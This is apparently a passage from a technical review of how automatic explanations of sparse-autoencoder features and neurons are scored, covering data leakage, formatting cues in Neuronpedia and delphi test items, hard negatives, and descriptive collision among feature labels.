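The simplest way to keep the explainer's examples out of the test is to divide them by excerpt. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) do this in their version of detection in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which describes the procedure in detail, each excerpt is a window of 21 tokens. The code finds a feature's 12 strongest activations whose windows do not overlap, gives 10 of these windows to the explainer and keeps 2 for the test. It then samples 7 windows from weaker activations, favouring the stronger of these, and gives 5 to the explainer and 2 to the test. The test also includes 10 random windows. The scorer sees the 14 test windows without marks and lists the ones it expects to activate the feature.

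No window is used as both an exemplar and a test item, but an exemplar and a test item can still come from the same document. The score is plain accuracy, so a scorer that lists nothing gets all ten random windows right (except the rare one in which the feature fires) and scores 71 percent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the same pipeline with only 2 random windows and 10 of the weaker activating ones. With those counts, listing nothing would score 14 percent and listing everything 86 percent. The counts may be a mistake, since the paper otherwise follows SAEBench's defaults, but if they are correct, its scores are not comparable with SAEBench's.

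In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research lab, described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Before choosing any excerpts, they split a collection of chat conversations and web pages into three equal parts for training, validation and testing. A neuron's exemplars are the excerpts in the training part that activate it most strongly, and most of the scoring items are chosen the same way from another part. Each conversation supplies only its opening tokens, so no conversation can supply both an exemplar and a scoring item. For web pages, Choi and colleagues say each excerpt comes from a single document, which leaves open whether one document can supply several excerpts.

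Both methods use new text, but Choi and colleagues test mostly at the top of the neuron's activation range, where the exemplars also come from. They acknowledge that their scores do not represent weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues instead sample across the range, using ten test items from each tenth of it and 100 non-activating ones. Explanations written from the strongest exemplars missed weaker activations, and a test on only the strongest excerpts would have hidden how much they missed. However, these explanations were better than others at rejecting non-activating text.

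### Choosing among 25 descriptions

For each neuron, Choi and colleagues sampled 25 descriptions and kept the one with the highest simulation score on 25 validation excerpts, 20 strongly activating and 5 random. Those excerpts are no longer held out for the chosen description, because they were used to select it. An unbiased score needs a third set of excerpts, so Choi and colleagues also had a test set.

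They scored the winning descriptions of 100 random neurons on both parts. The test scores were often slightly lower, and the two scores differed by 0.04 on average. It is unclear whether this is an average of absolute differences. If it is, some of it is sampling noise. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, so the selection barely changed which neurons looked well explained. Still, 0.04 is as large as the gain Lee and colleagues got from changing the format of GPT-3.5's prompt.

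Most of the scores that Choi and colleagues report are validation scores, because scoring every neuron again on the test part would have taken 116 GPU hours. This matters little for comparisons between two explainers that each had 25 attempts. But they also find that the best score keeps rising as the explainer writes more descriptions, and part of that rise must come from luck on the validation excerpts. They did use the test part to compare the explainer with a human annotator, who tried about three descriptions per neuron with validation scores as feedback. Validation scores would have favored the explainer in that comparison because it had 25 tries.

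The training data for their scorer, a fine-tuned language model, also included the true activations of a few thousand neurons (under one percent of the total) on validation excerpts. For those neurons, the scorer may already have seen items that were new to the explainer.

### Copies of the same text

Even splitting the data by document fails to keep test examples unseen if the same passage appears in many documents, as licences, cookie notices and reprinted news do in web text. Choosing excerpts by activation strength makes the problem worse. A language model like GPT-2 computes a token's activations from that token and the text before it, so copies of a strongly activating passage tend to have nearly the same activation and be selected together.

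Suppose that six of a feature's twelve strongest windows are copies of one cookie notice, and that two of the twelve are chosen at random for the test while the explainer reads the other ten. The test will contain at least one copy 77 percent of the time, and the explainer will have read at least four others. "Cookie notices" will then look like a good explanation even if the feature responds to something else in the notice.

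The remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the whole collection before dividing it. Karvonen and colleagues do a little of this in another of their tests, dropping the first 150 characters of code files to avoid licence headers. They mention nothing similar for explanation scores.

Some repetition comes from the pipeline. Choi and colleagues start every excerpt with the same 30 tokens of chat formatting, so a neuron's activations on those tokens are the same in all three parts. Because excerpts are at most 95 tokens long, at least 30 percent of each one adds no new evidence about the neuron.

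### Ten reused examples in delphi

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that delphi, EleutherAI's code library for detection and fuzzing, gives the scorer some of the same excerpts as the explainer, although it is meant to give them different ones. Of the 50 activating test examples for each feature, 10 had also been among the explainer's exemplars. The code selects both groups at random but restarts the random number generator from the same seed, so the second selection partly repeats the first.

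Chen did not measure how much this raises scores. As an example, an explanation that identifies 70 percent of the 40 unseen activating excerpts and all ten reused ones would get 38 of 50 right, which raises its recall from 0.70 to 0.76 and its balanced accuracy by 0.03. The increase is smaller for better explanations. It is largest for explanations that merely list phrases from the exemplars, a kind of failure that held-out data should expose.

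Chen found the leak in a recent version of delphi while rebuilding its sampler for another purpose. Scores from earlier versions may or may not have the same problem. Anyone with saved exemplars and test items can check by looking for matches between the two.

### Marks that give away the answer

The rest of Chen's audit concerns explanation-free rules, which answer test items without using the explanation or the words of the excerpt. They use only details of how the items were built, such as token positions, marks or the order of excerpts. If such a rule scores well, a high score on the same items does not by itself show that the explanation is good.

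Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Chen sampled 500 random features from one SAE for GPT-2 small. These features had 1,001 stored runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70b. A typical run has 20 activating excerpts and 5 non-activating ones, all with certain tokens marked.

Neuronpedia crops each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3 percent of excerpts. Because the marks in these excerpts show where the feature fires, they nearly always include the ninth token, whereas the marks in non-activating excerpts almost never do. A rule that classifies an excerpt as activating whenever its middle token is marked therefore reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the stored language-model scorers. The rule scored higher than Gemini on 312 runs and lower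 on 59, and higher than Llama on 437 and lower on 23.

The crop would also help in simulation. Predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others, on every excerpt and for every feature, gives an average correlation of 0.732.

The fuzzing result depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia did not save the originals. Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. The marks on activating excerpts follow from the stored activations, but where the marks fall on non-activating excerpts depends on the inferred random seed. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were instead spread at random, about one in five of those excerpts would have a mark in the centre. The rule's score would then drop to 0.880, and it would no longer be clearly ahead of the scorers, since it would score higher on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

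The number of marks is a cue that does not depend on the seed. In activating excerpts, the program marks only tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the excerpt's highest. To decide how many tokens to mark in non-activating excerpts, it counts every token on which the feature fires at all, averages this count over the activating excerpts and rounds up. As a result, non-activating excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. All the non-activating excerpts in a run have the same number of marks, so a rule that classifies any excerpt with a different number as activating scores 0.969 without using the positions of the marks.

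Chen found related cues in newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and in items built with delphi's current code.

| Fuzzing items | Rule that checks one position | Rule that counts marks | Stored language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting | 0.978 | 0.944 | none |
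| delphi, centred excerpts | 0.994 | 0.935 | none |

The Gemma excerpts are 127 tokens long and have the peak anywhere, so the centre rule is hardly better than chance, but the count still gives the answer away. In delphi's default setting the peak is no longer in a fixed place either. The code introduces a new cue, however, by always marking the same position in non-activating excerpts, three quarters of the way through. Only 4.3 percent of activating excerpts have a mark there, so a rule can say yes whenever that position has none. Centring the excerpts cancels this cue because the peak then falls on that very position, but another mark that the code always adds is just as revealing. (Chen picked the position for the 0.994 after seeing the data, so that figure is somewhat flattering.)

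### How well such rules can do

Chen gives an exact limit for rules that read only the marks. Let V be the largest difference between the two kinds of items in how often their marks have some property, whatever the property is. Then no such rule can have a balanced accuracy above

(1 + V)/2.

The reason is short. If a rule says yes to a share p of the activating items and a share q of the others, its balanced accuracy is (p + 1 − q)/2, which is the same as (1 + p − q)/2. "The rule says yes" is itself a property of the marks, so p − q cannot exceed V. (Statisticians call V the total variation distance between the two distributions of marks.)

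In delphi's default items, the fixed position lacks a mark in 95.7 percent of activating excerpts and in none of the others. V is therefore at least 0.957, which gives the 0.978 in the table. If both kinds of items have the same distribution of marks, V is zero and every rule that uses only the marks performs at chance. The limit applies to any scorer that looks only at the marks, but we can't infer from it whether a language model has detected the pattern.

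### The order of OpenAI's excerpts

Simulation items have no marks, but a scorer can get a positive correlation on top-and-random text just by telling the strongly activating excerpts from the random ones. Chen measured the size of this effect on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's 2023 release.

The release lists each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations average 0.160. This rule does better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. A correlation of 0.2 on these files therefore requires no knowledge of which words a neuron responds to. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited that order.

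To separate the two kinds of success, Chen splits the correlation into a part from within excerpts and a part from between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here η² is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between the excerpts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The term r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each set's average within each excerpt. The term r_b is the correlation between those true and predicted averages across excerpts, with longer excerpts given more weight.

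If a prediction is constant within each excerpt, η̂ = 1 and the first term vanishes, so the score is r_b η, which is at most η. On OpenAI's files η averages 0.288, so predicting only each excerpt's average activation would score much higher than GPT-4.

GPT-4's r_w is nevertheless 0.143. Putting Chen's average values into the formula gives contributions of about 0.13 from within excerpts and 0.02 from between them. These figures are approximate because multiplying averages generally doesn't give the average of the products, but they suggest that most of GPT-4's modest score came from picking out the right tokens.

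Splitting the score into between-excerpt and within-excerpt parts can change how we interpret a comparison of scorers. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. On the same explanations and excerpts, Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between excerpts and 0.010 from differences within them. Jev had no lead when Chen correlated ranks instead of values.

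### Removing the cues

To remove the position cue, Chen built new excerpts for 49 of the GPT-2 features by taking 64-token windows from web text and placing the peak at a random position. Each feature had five activating windows and five random ones. On these excerpts, the centre rule's correlation was 0.003, and the best single position for all features, chosen after seeing the results, reached only 0.015. Excerpts still differ in average activation, so the between-excerpt part of the score has to be reported separately.

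Chen had first tried an easier approach, joining Neuronpedia's short excerpts into longer passages, but this only moved the peaks to the centres of the four pieces. A rule that used those positions scored 0.496, and Jev scored no higher.

Repeating this work requires beginning each text with the special token that normally marks the start of a sequence. Without it, GPT-2's internal values for the first real word were about 29 times as large as for the others, and that word accounted for most of the SAE's activation. The median correlation between Chen's recomputed activations on the original excerpts and Neuronpedia's was 0.082 without the token and 0.978 with it.

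The mark cues also have a possible remedy, which Chen derived but did not use to build or score any items. For each non-activating excerpt, the program could copy the marks of a randomly chosen activating excerpt of the same feature and length. Activating and non-activating excerpts would then have the same distribution of marks, so V would be zero in expectation, and no rule fixed in advance that uses only the marks could be expected to beat chance. The method suits Neuronpedia's fuzzing, where the feature does not fire in the negatives. In EleutherAI's original version, the negatives are activating text with the wrong tokens marked, so if every excerpt is centred on its peak, copied marks would usually land on the right token and spoil the item.

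### Shuffled explanations

Another control leaves the items alone and changes the explanation. The scorer receives an explanation written for a different component, and a score that stays high must come from something other than the explanation. Paulo and colleagues include random explanations in some of their plots for comparison. (Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, use a different baseline, in which the network itself has random weights.)

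On Chen's new windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within excerpts. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models used the explanations. But Llama did no better than a rule that picks the best position for each feature after seeing the true activations, which averages 0.171. With only ten windows, even random positions leave some room for lucky guesses.

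Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every explanation-free rule on the same items and falls to the level of those rules or below when the explanations are shuffled. The first requirement seems too strict. On Neuronpedia's original excerpts, Jev scored 0.478, well below the centre rule, which ignores the explanations. But shuffling the explanations removed 94 percent of Jev's score, so Jev was clearly using them.

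Shuffling the explanations is not a sufficient check either. Chen trained a small language model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's excerpts, given the explanation and the text, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. Shuffling the explanations reduced this score by 69 percent, but the same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83 percent of the original score. A wrong explanation can mislead a scorer, so shuffling may lower the score by much more than the right explanation raises it. Comparing with a scorer trained or prompted to work without explanations gives a better estimate of what the right explanation contributes.

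A shuffled explanation is also usually about an unrelated subject, so even a much too broad explanation can beat it. Beating it shows only that an explanation is better than one picked at random.

### Did the cues change any conclusions?

A scorer that used the centre cue consistently would have scored 0.979 on Neuronpedia's items. The stored scorers got 0.838, so they can't have relied on it much. Chen tested this more directly with three scorers on 50 features, using the few items where the cue points to the wrong answer. Of 11 activating excerpts without a mark in the centre, the scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10. They rejected all 5 non-activating excerpts that had one. These results are consistent with scorers that read the text, but 16 items per scorer are too few to rule out a small effect of the cue.

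It is less clear whether the language models used the mark count. Features on which the count rule did well also tended to get higher scores from the models, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This could be because the models used the count, or because features that fire on one sharply defined token are easier for both the models and the rule.

Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features look best explained, using Jev's simulation scores for 49 features. Chen decided beforehand to count the cue as harmful if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new windows. The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the new windows, which did not meet the criterion. Chen concluded that the crop affects the scores but that harm to the ranking was "not shown".

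This is weak evidence of safety. When Chen tried the criterion on artificial rankings, it did not detect harm until the cue had a weight of 0.6 in the mixture, so it could easily miss a moderate reordering. Random halves of the same set of excerpts also agreed with each other more closely (0.925) than the two sets did (0.888), so the order did change a little between sets. That change can't be attributed to the position of the peak alone, because the excerpts also differ in length and in the share of non-activating text. A similar order on two sets of items also does not make a ranking reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) find that the top-ranked features change with a new draw of examples.

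Choosing between explanations of the same feature was harder to test. Most of the 49 features had two explanations on Neuronpedia, and for 36 of them the same explanation scored best on both sets of excerpts. But the best-scoring explanation changed just as often between two halves of a single set as between the two sets. With ten windows per feature, Jev could not determine which explanation was better, even within one set.

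Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on the new windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to the crop, again because the excerpts differ in other ways. Still, explanations that score 0.48 in one pipeline and 0.33 in another may be equally good.

Nearly all of the evidence on stored fuzzing runs comes from one SAE, the only one for which Chen found many such runs. The Gemma figures come from 27 runs for 12 features, and the delphi figures come from items that Chen built with delphi's code, not from published results. It is therefore unknown how common these cues are in other published scores. Checking is easy if researchers have saved the items with the scores, including the marks and the order of the excerpts, because a rule that ignores the explanation needs no language model.

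## Experiments with harder non-activating examples

Even a test without reused excerpts or telltale marks can give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. Suppose the scorer now makes mistakes on the earlier "stop" feature, which fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". The feature fires on 1 excerpt in 1,000, and 1 percent of the other excerpts are confusable because they contain "stop" in some other phrase. Given the explanation "the word *stop*", the scorer accepts 90 percent of the activating excerpts, but it also wrongly accepts 60 percent of the confusable ones and 0.1 percent of the rest.

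Overall, the scorer wrongly accepts 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.7 percent, of non-activating text. A test with 50 random negatives will therefore show no errors about 70 percent of the time. But in a million excerpts of natural text, the scorer accepts 900 on which the feature fires and nearly 7,000 on which it doesn't, so its precision is only about 0.11.

### Combining random and hard negatives

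Hard negatives reveal the problem, but they need the right weight. Let q be the share of excerpts on which the feature fires, R the recall, and h the confusable share of non-activating text. Let a be the rate at which the scorer wrongly accepts confusable excerpts and b the rate for other non-activating excerpts. Then

F = ha + (1 − h)b and precision = qR / (qR + (1 − q)F),

where F is the rate of wrong acceptance over all non-activating text. The numerator is the chance that a random excerpt activates the feature and the scorer accepts it. The other term in the denominator is the chance that the excerpt doesn't activate the feature and the scorer accepts it anyway. Here that gives 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0070), or 0.11.

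Activating excerpts give R, hard negatives give a, and random text without the confusable excerpts gives b. Counting over a large body of text gives q and h without calling the scorer.

| What the scorer judges | Non-activating text wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of activating and random non-activating excerpts | 0.7% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Equal numbers of activating and confusable excerpts | 60% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
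| Natural text | 0.7% | 0.95 | 0.11 |

A score on hard negatives describes only the confusable 1 percent, so it is not an error rate on natural text. Using 60 percent as the error rate for all non-activating text would give a precision of 0.0015, which is 76 times too low. Precision also depends on how rare the feature is. If the feature fired on 1 excerpt in 10,000, which is still more often than Paulo and colleagues report for SAE features, the same explanation and scorer would have a precision of 0.013.

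Hard negatives are better than random ones for comparing explanations. Suppose that with a second explanation, the scorer accepts only 5 percent of the confusable text, and everything else is unchanged. On 50 random negatives, the scorer makes no mistakes 70 percent of the time with the first explanation and 93 percent of the time with the second, so a single test will often fail to separate them. On 50 hard negatives, it makes about 30 mistakes with the first explanation and two or three with the second.

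For estimating precision, however, most of the negatives should still be random. With 100 negatives and the rates above, the estimate of F is most accurate with about 14 confusable excerpts and 86 others. Non-confusable excerpts make up 99 percent of non-activating text, so a single mistake among the 86 changes the estimate a lot. The typical error with this split is still about half of F, but with 100 purely random negatives it is larger than F.

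The formula also requires the hard negatives to be a random sample from a defined group whose share of the text is known, such as all excerpts that contain *stop*. The 50 excerpts that most resemble the activating ones don't meet this requirement, because they were chosen for being the most similar and no weight makes them representative. A researcher can fix this by setting a similarity cut-off, counting the excerpts above it and drawing 50 of those at random.

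### Where hard negatives come from

Random excerpts are enough to show that a very broad explanation is wrong, without hard negatives. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of Neuronpedia labels that it claims to improve. One feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", although it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Such verbs are so common that a handful of random excerpts would include some on which the feature doesn't fire, showing that the label is too broad. The other label was "web development instructions", for a feature that *SAEExplainer* traces to the programming language Dart. Most random excerpts have nothing to do with web development, so the label could pass a test with 20 of them. Instructions for another programming language would be a much better test.

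One way to find such excerpts is to search for text similar to the activating excerpts. An embedding model can turn every excerpt into a vector, and a program can then look for silent excerpts whose vectors are close to those of the activating ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses a similarity-based search to find "close negative sentences". The results depend on what counts as similar. For the "stop" feature, the search might return sentences about perseverance, such as "keep going". These would show that the explanation "encouragement" is wrong, but they wouldn't show whether "the word *stop*" is wrong too.

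A plain text search for the feature's own tokens handles that case better. It finds places where "stop" occurs but the feature does not fire, and counting them gives h. For the film-title feature, it would find "hates" in ordinary sentences, which would test whether the title matters. This method works best for features that fire on a few specific tokens. A feature that fires throughout French text has no short list of tokens to search for, and most of its tokens occur only in French text.

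Other features can supply negatives too. If a neighbouring feature fires on "bus stop" and "full stop", the excerpts where it fires but the "don't stop" feature doesn't are hard negatives. Researchers can define a neighbour as a feature that often fires on the same text, or as one with a similar decoder direction. A feature's decoder direction is its column in the matrix D, the vector it adds to the SAE's reconstruction when it fires. This method needs no knowledge of the subject, and the recorded activations give the share of text on which the neighbour fires, so the results can go into the weighted estimate. But it can only find confusions for which the dictionary has a feature.

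Small edits produce the closest matches. Changing "don't stop" to "don't start" or "will stop" leaves the rest of the excerpt unchanged, so any change in the activation comes from the edit. The researcher has to run the model again to check that the feature no longer activates. Edits can also be used to try to activate a feature. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma et al., 2026) tests features that supposedly represent reasoning by inserting tokens into text, and also uses counterexamples written by a language model. Edited sentences have no natural frequency, so the error rate on them can't be used in the precision formula.

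### Length, position and near misses

Hard negatives can bring back the giveaways that Chen found in published test items. If a program crops activating excerpts around the strongest token but takes negatives from a search for similar paragraphs, the position of the relevant word may separate the two. The remedy is to crop both in the same way. For negatives found by text search, the shared token should be where the activating token would be. For negatives from a neighbouring feature, it should be the neighbour's strongest token. Edited excerpts match almost automatically. (In fuzzing, the number and placement of marks have to match as well.)

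Excerpt length can reveal which excerpts are activating, even when a single rule produces all of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses excerpts of a target token and up to 32 tokens before it. A feature that fires at the start of a text therefore has very short activating excerpts, while most of its random negatives are full length. In the paper's SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, 62 features fire almost exclusively at the first position. The explanation "the beginning of a text" would deserve its high score on such a feature, but a scorer that had only learned to accept short excerpts would do just as well with a wrong explanation.

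Another problem is that some non-activating examples nearly activate the feature. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, a feature is inactive on a token if 64 others have larger values, even if its own value is only slightly lower. The same phrase can therefore activate the feature in one excerpt but not in another, depending on the surrounding text. No short explanation of the phrase can predict this, so a test with many such examples penalizes good explanations. Researchers can identify these examples by recording each feature's value before the TopK step, and report them separately from excerpts in which the feature was never close to activating.

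Weak activations cause the opposite problem. Suppose an explanation perfectly describes a feature's activations in the upper three quarters of its range, and those in the lowest quarter are noise. If the test samples all quarters equally, the AUROC can't exceed 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.875. One could count only stronger activations as positives, but the weak ones would then have to be excluded, because counting them as negatives would penalize an explanation for accepting text on which the feature does fire. Excluding them makes the test easier, and its score covers only the stronger activations.

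Yes-or-no tests also can't check whether an explanation correctly ranks weak and strong activations, however hard the negatives are. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares scoring methods on 80 artificial features. Each feature has one correct explanation and one that swaps the text giving high activations with the text giving medium ones, so both explanations predict firing on the same excerpts. The yes-or-no and fuzzing-style methods scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 features, compared with 67 for a method that predicts coarse levels of activation.

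### Negatives aimed at one explanation

Finding hard negatives by searching for an explanation's mistakes is an efficient way to refute the explanation, but the resulting scores can't be compared between explanations. The broad "stop" explanation leads to nearly 7,000 wrong acceptances in a million excerpts. If another explanation of the same feature led to only 20, a search for 20 mistakes would still succeed with both, and each would reject none of its 20 negatives.

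Scoring every explanation on negatives collected from one explanation's mistakes is also unfair. If the negatives are 20 mistakes made with the broad explanation, that explanation scores 0 on them by construction, while the narrow one, "*stop* after *don't*", correctly excludes all 20. If the negatives were instead mistakes made with the narrow explanation (perhaps "don't stop" in a song title where the feature does not activate), the narrow explanation would score 0. Either set can show that a particular explanation is wrong in particular cases, but not which of the two is more accurate.

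Comparisons between explanations are fairer if the researcher uses the feature's tokens, activating text or neighbours to choose the negatives before reading any explanation. Another option is to pool the mistakes made with every candidate explanation and score all the candidates on the whole set. This works less well when a new explanation is added later, because nobody has searched for its mistakes, so it will look better than the older ones.

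### Revising explanations against close negatives

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi argue that automatic explanations of SAE features tend to be too broad and that they ignore polysemanticity. They propose three changes. The close negatives described above make it easier to falsify an explanation, a structured format divides the explanation into parts, and a tree-based method refines explanations over several rounds. They report that the structured format and the tree-based method improve explanations, and that the close negatives expose biases in existing methods. In a later paper, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) says the main bias is the same preference for recall over precision that Gao and colleagues had noticed in simulation.

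The three changes address different errors, so it matters which of them produces a gain. Suppose a feature fires on legal terms in half of its excerpts and on last names in the other half. The explanation "legal terms" has a recall of 0.5. A broader phrase, such as "words common in formal documents", has a higher recall but also fits a lot of text on which the feature does not fire. A two-part explanation, "legal terms" and "last names", can cover both meanings without fitting so much other text. The two-part format therefore helps with features that have several meanings, even if the test contains only random negatives.

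A structured explanation needs a separate set of negatives for each part, because any part can be too broad. If an explanation lists legal subjects and last names, fifty negatives about legal subjects would not show that the feature fires only on the last names of athletes. Adding parts can also add false positives, because text that fits any one part counts as a prediction that the feature fires. A long list can therefore reach high recall by covering one exemplar after another. Close negatives are the natural way to check for this.

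Revision helps most when the feedback includes the kind of text that the explanation wrongly accepts. Random negatives rarely include such text, so they give the explainer little evidence that "the word *stop*" is too broad. One mistake on "bus stop" is enough to suggest a narrower explanation. But once the explainer has seen that excerpt, it is no longer held out, and the revision may only add "but not bus stops". The final score should therefore come from new close negatives, preferably from other documents and with confusions that the explainer hasn't seen, such as "full stop".

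A tree-based search also produces many candidate explanations, so the best score may be partly due to luck. Reporting how the original explanations score on the same new negatives would show how much the rewriting itself contributed to any improvement.

### Random and hard negatives in eight models

Delisle and Tan tested the same explanations against both random and hard negatives, in SAEs for eight language models. Their main subject was a flaw in how researchers identify important features. In many language models, a few activations are so large that one direction accounts for up to 99.9 percent of the variance in the model's internal activations. SAEs reconstruct this direction from an arbitrary group of features. Removing one of these features does a lot of damage, which makes it look important, but an SAE retrained from a different starting point usually won't contain it. Their remedy,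 called bypass, removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. They wanted to know whether bypass also made the important features easier to explain.

The exemplars and test items came from separate sets of Wikipedia articles, each with about 500,000 tokens, so the explanations were tested on unseen data. For each feature, the explainer saw up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, then wrote a one-sentence explanation. The test had up to 50 activating examples from all four quarters, 50 random negatives and up to 50 hard negatives. Hard negatives were excerpts in which the feature did not activate but another feature with a similar decoder direction did.

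Qwen2.5-32B wrote explanations and Mistral-Small-24B scored them, and then the two models switched roles. No model scored its own explanations, so an explanation could not benefit from a scorer with the same habits of phrasing. The scorer graded each excerpt by how much more probable it rated "Yes" than "No" as the answer to whether the feature fires. The explanation's score was the AUROC of these grades.

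Delisle and Tan included 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, which are the best guide to ordinary explanations. With standard SAEs and Qwen as the explainer, the AUROC averaged over the eight models was 0.79 against random negatives and 0.68 against hard ones. With Mistral as the explainer, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68. Harder negatives therefore removed 30 to 40 percent of the explanations' advantage over chance (0.5). They also eliminated the small lead of the pairing with Qwen as the explainer, but more than one role changed between the pairings, so that lead can't be attributed to the explainer alone.

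For the 100 most important features of each SAE, the conclusion about bypass depends on the choice of negatives. The table gives the AUROC with bypass minus the AUROC without it, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
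| Pythia-160M | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.19 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The paper's main text reports results for random negatives, where the first five models improve whichever model writes the explanations. Against hard negatives, the average gain for these five falls from 0.20 to 0.14 with Qwen as the explainer and from 0.08 to 0.02 with Mistral. Only Pythia-1.4B still clearly improves with Mistral. Delisle and Tan calculated confidence intervals only for random negatives, and the intervals for Mistral's explanations extend about 0.04 or 0.05 to either side. If the differences for hard negatives are about as noisy, those of 0.03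 or less could easily be zero.

Bypass therefore seems to make important features in these five models easier to distinguish from random text. The evidence that it does the same for related text is weaker and depends on the pair of language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores fell with both random and hard negatives, and about twice as much with the hard ones.

The hard-negative scores are harder to compare between SAEs because a feature's negatives come from its neighbours in the same SAE, so bypass changes the negatives along with the features. If a feature has no close neighbours, its negatives come from distant ones and may not be hard. For the important features of the standard Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, with Mistral writing the explanations, the AUROC was higher against hard negatives (0.63) than against random ones (0.59). Closer neighbours after bypass could explain part of the shrinking gain.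 Scoring both SAEs on negatives chosen by text search would help to settle this, because the search can apply the same rule to both without using either dictionary.

Low scores against neighbours don't always mean an explanation is bad. When an SAE divides the dominant direction among an arbitrary group of features, there may be no describable rule for which of them fires on a given token. Even the best possible explanation can then have an AUROC near 0.5.

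### When many features share an explanation

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when a whole group of features gets the same label. McCann calls this "descriptive collision" and measured it in labels that people had written for SAE features of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, in a project called Sparse Feature Circuits. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", was on 101 features, and 82 percent of the features shared their label with at least one other. (The counts for the two models add up to 747, of which McCann removes one duplicate, so it isn't clear how the total became 722.)

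McCann also expresses this in bits. Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. If n(a) features share a label a, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n(a) bits to identify the feature. The average over all features is 2.85 bits, so a label typically leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels in this collection concern singular and plural, so the features come disproportionately from one small area of grammar. A random sample from a dictionary would probably have fewer repeated labels. The labels also average only three words, whereas many automatic explanations are whole sentences, which will rarely match word for word. But counting only exact matches understates how often labels share a meaning, because it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels.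 McCann expects language models to repeat themselves even more than people do, but didn't test this.

McCann argues that existing scores can't detect collisions, where different features get the same explanation, because two such features must get the same score if they fire on exactly the same test items. Their scores must match, but that is no reason to think the explanation is wrong. If both features fire on all plural nouns and nothing else, "plural nouns" is correct for both. If one fires only on plural nouns in algebra and the other only on those in biology, the explanation is too broad for each, and an ordinary detection test will reveal this if its negatives include plural nouns from other subjects. Many harmful collisions are therefore cases of low precision, which hard negatives already address.

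The annotators' notes suggest that some of the collisions are of this kind. The notes describe various "plural nouns" features as active in "algebra contexts", in "scientific contexts" or in several languages. The annotators had noticed these differences but left them out of the labels.

McCann's remedy is discrimination scoring, which asks whether an explanation separates a feature from its neighbours.

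1. Find the k features that overlap most with the feature being tested. Overlap is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each neighbour, sample m pairs of texts. In each pair, only the tested feature fires on one text and only the neighbour fires on the other.
3. Give a scorer the tested feature's explanation and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
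4. Report the share of pairs in which the text that activates the tested feature gets the higher probability.

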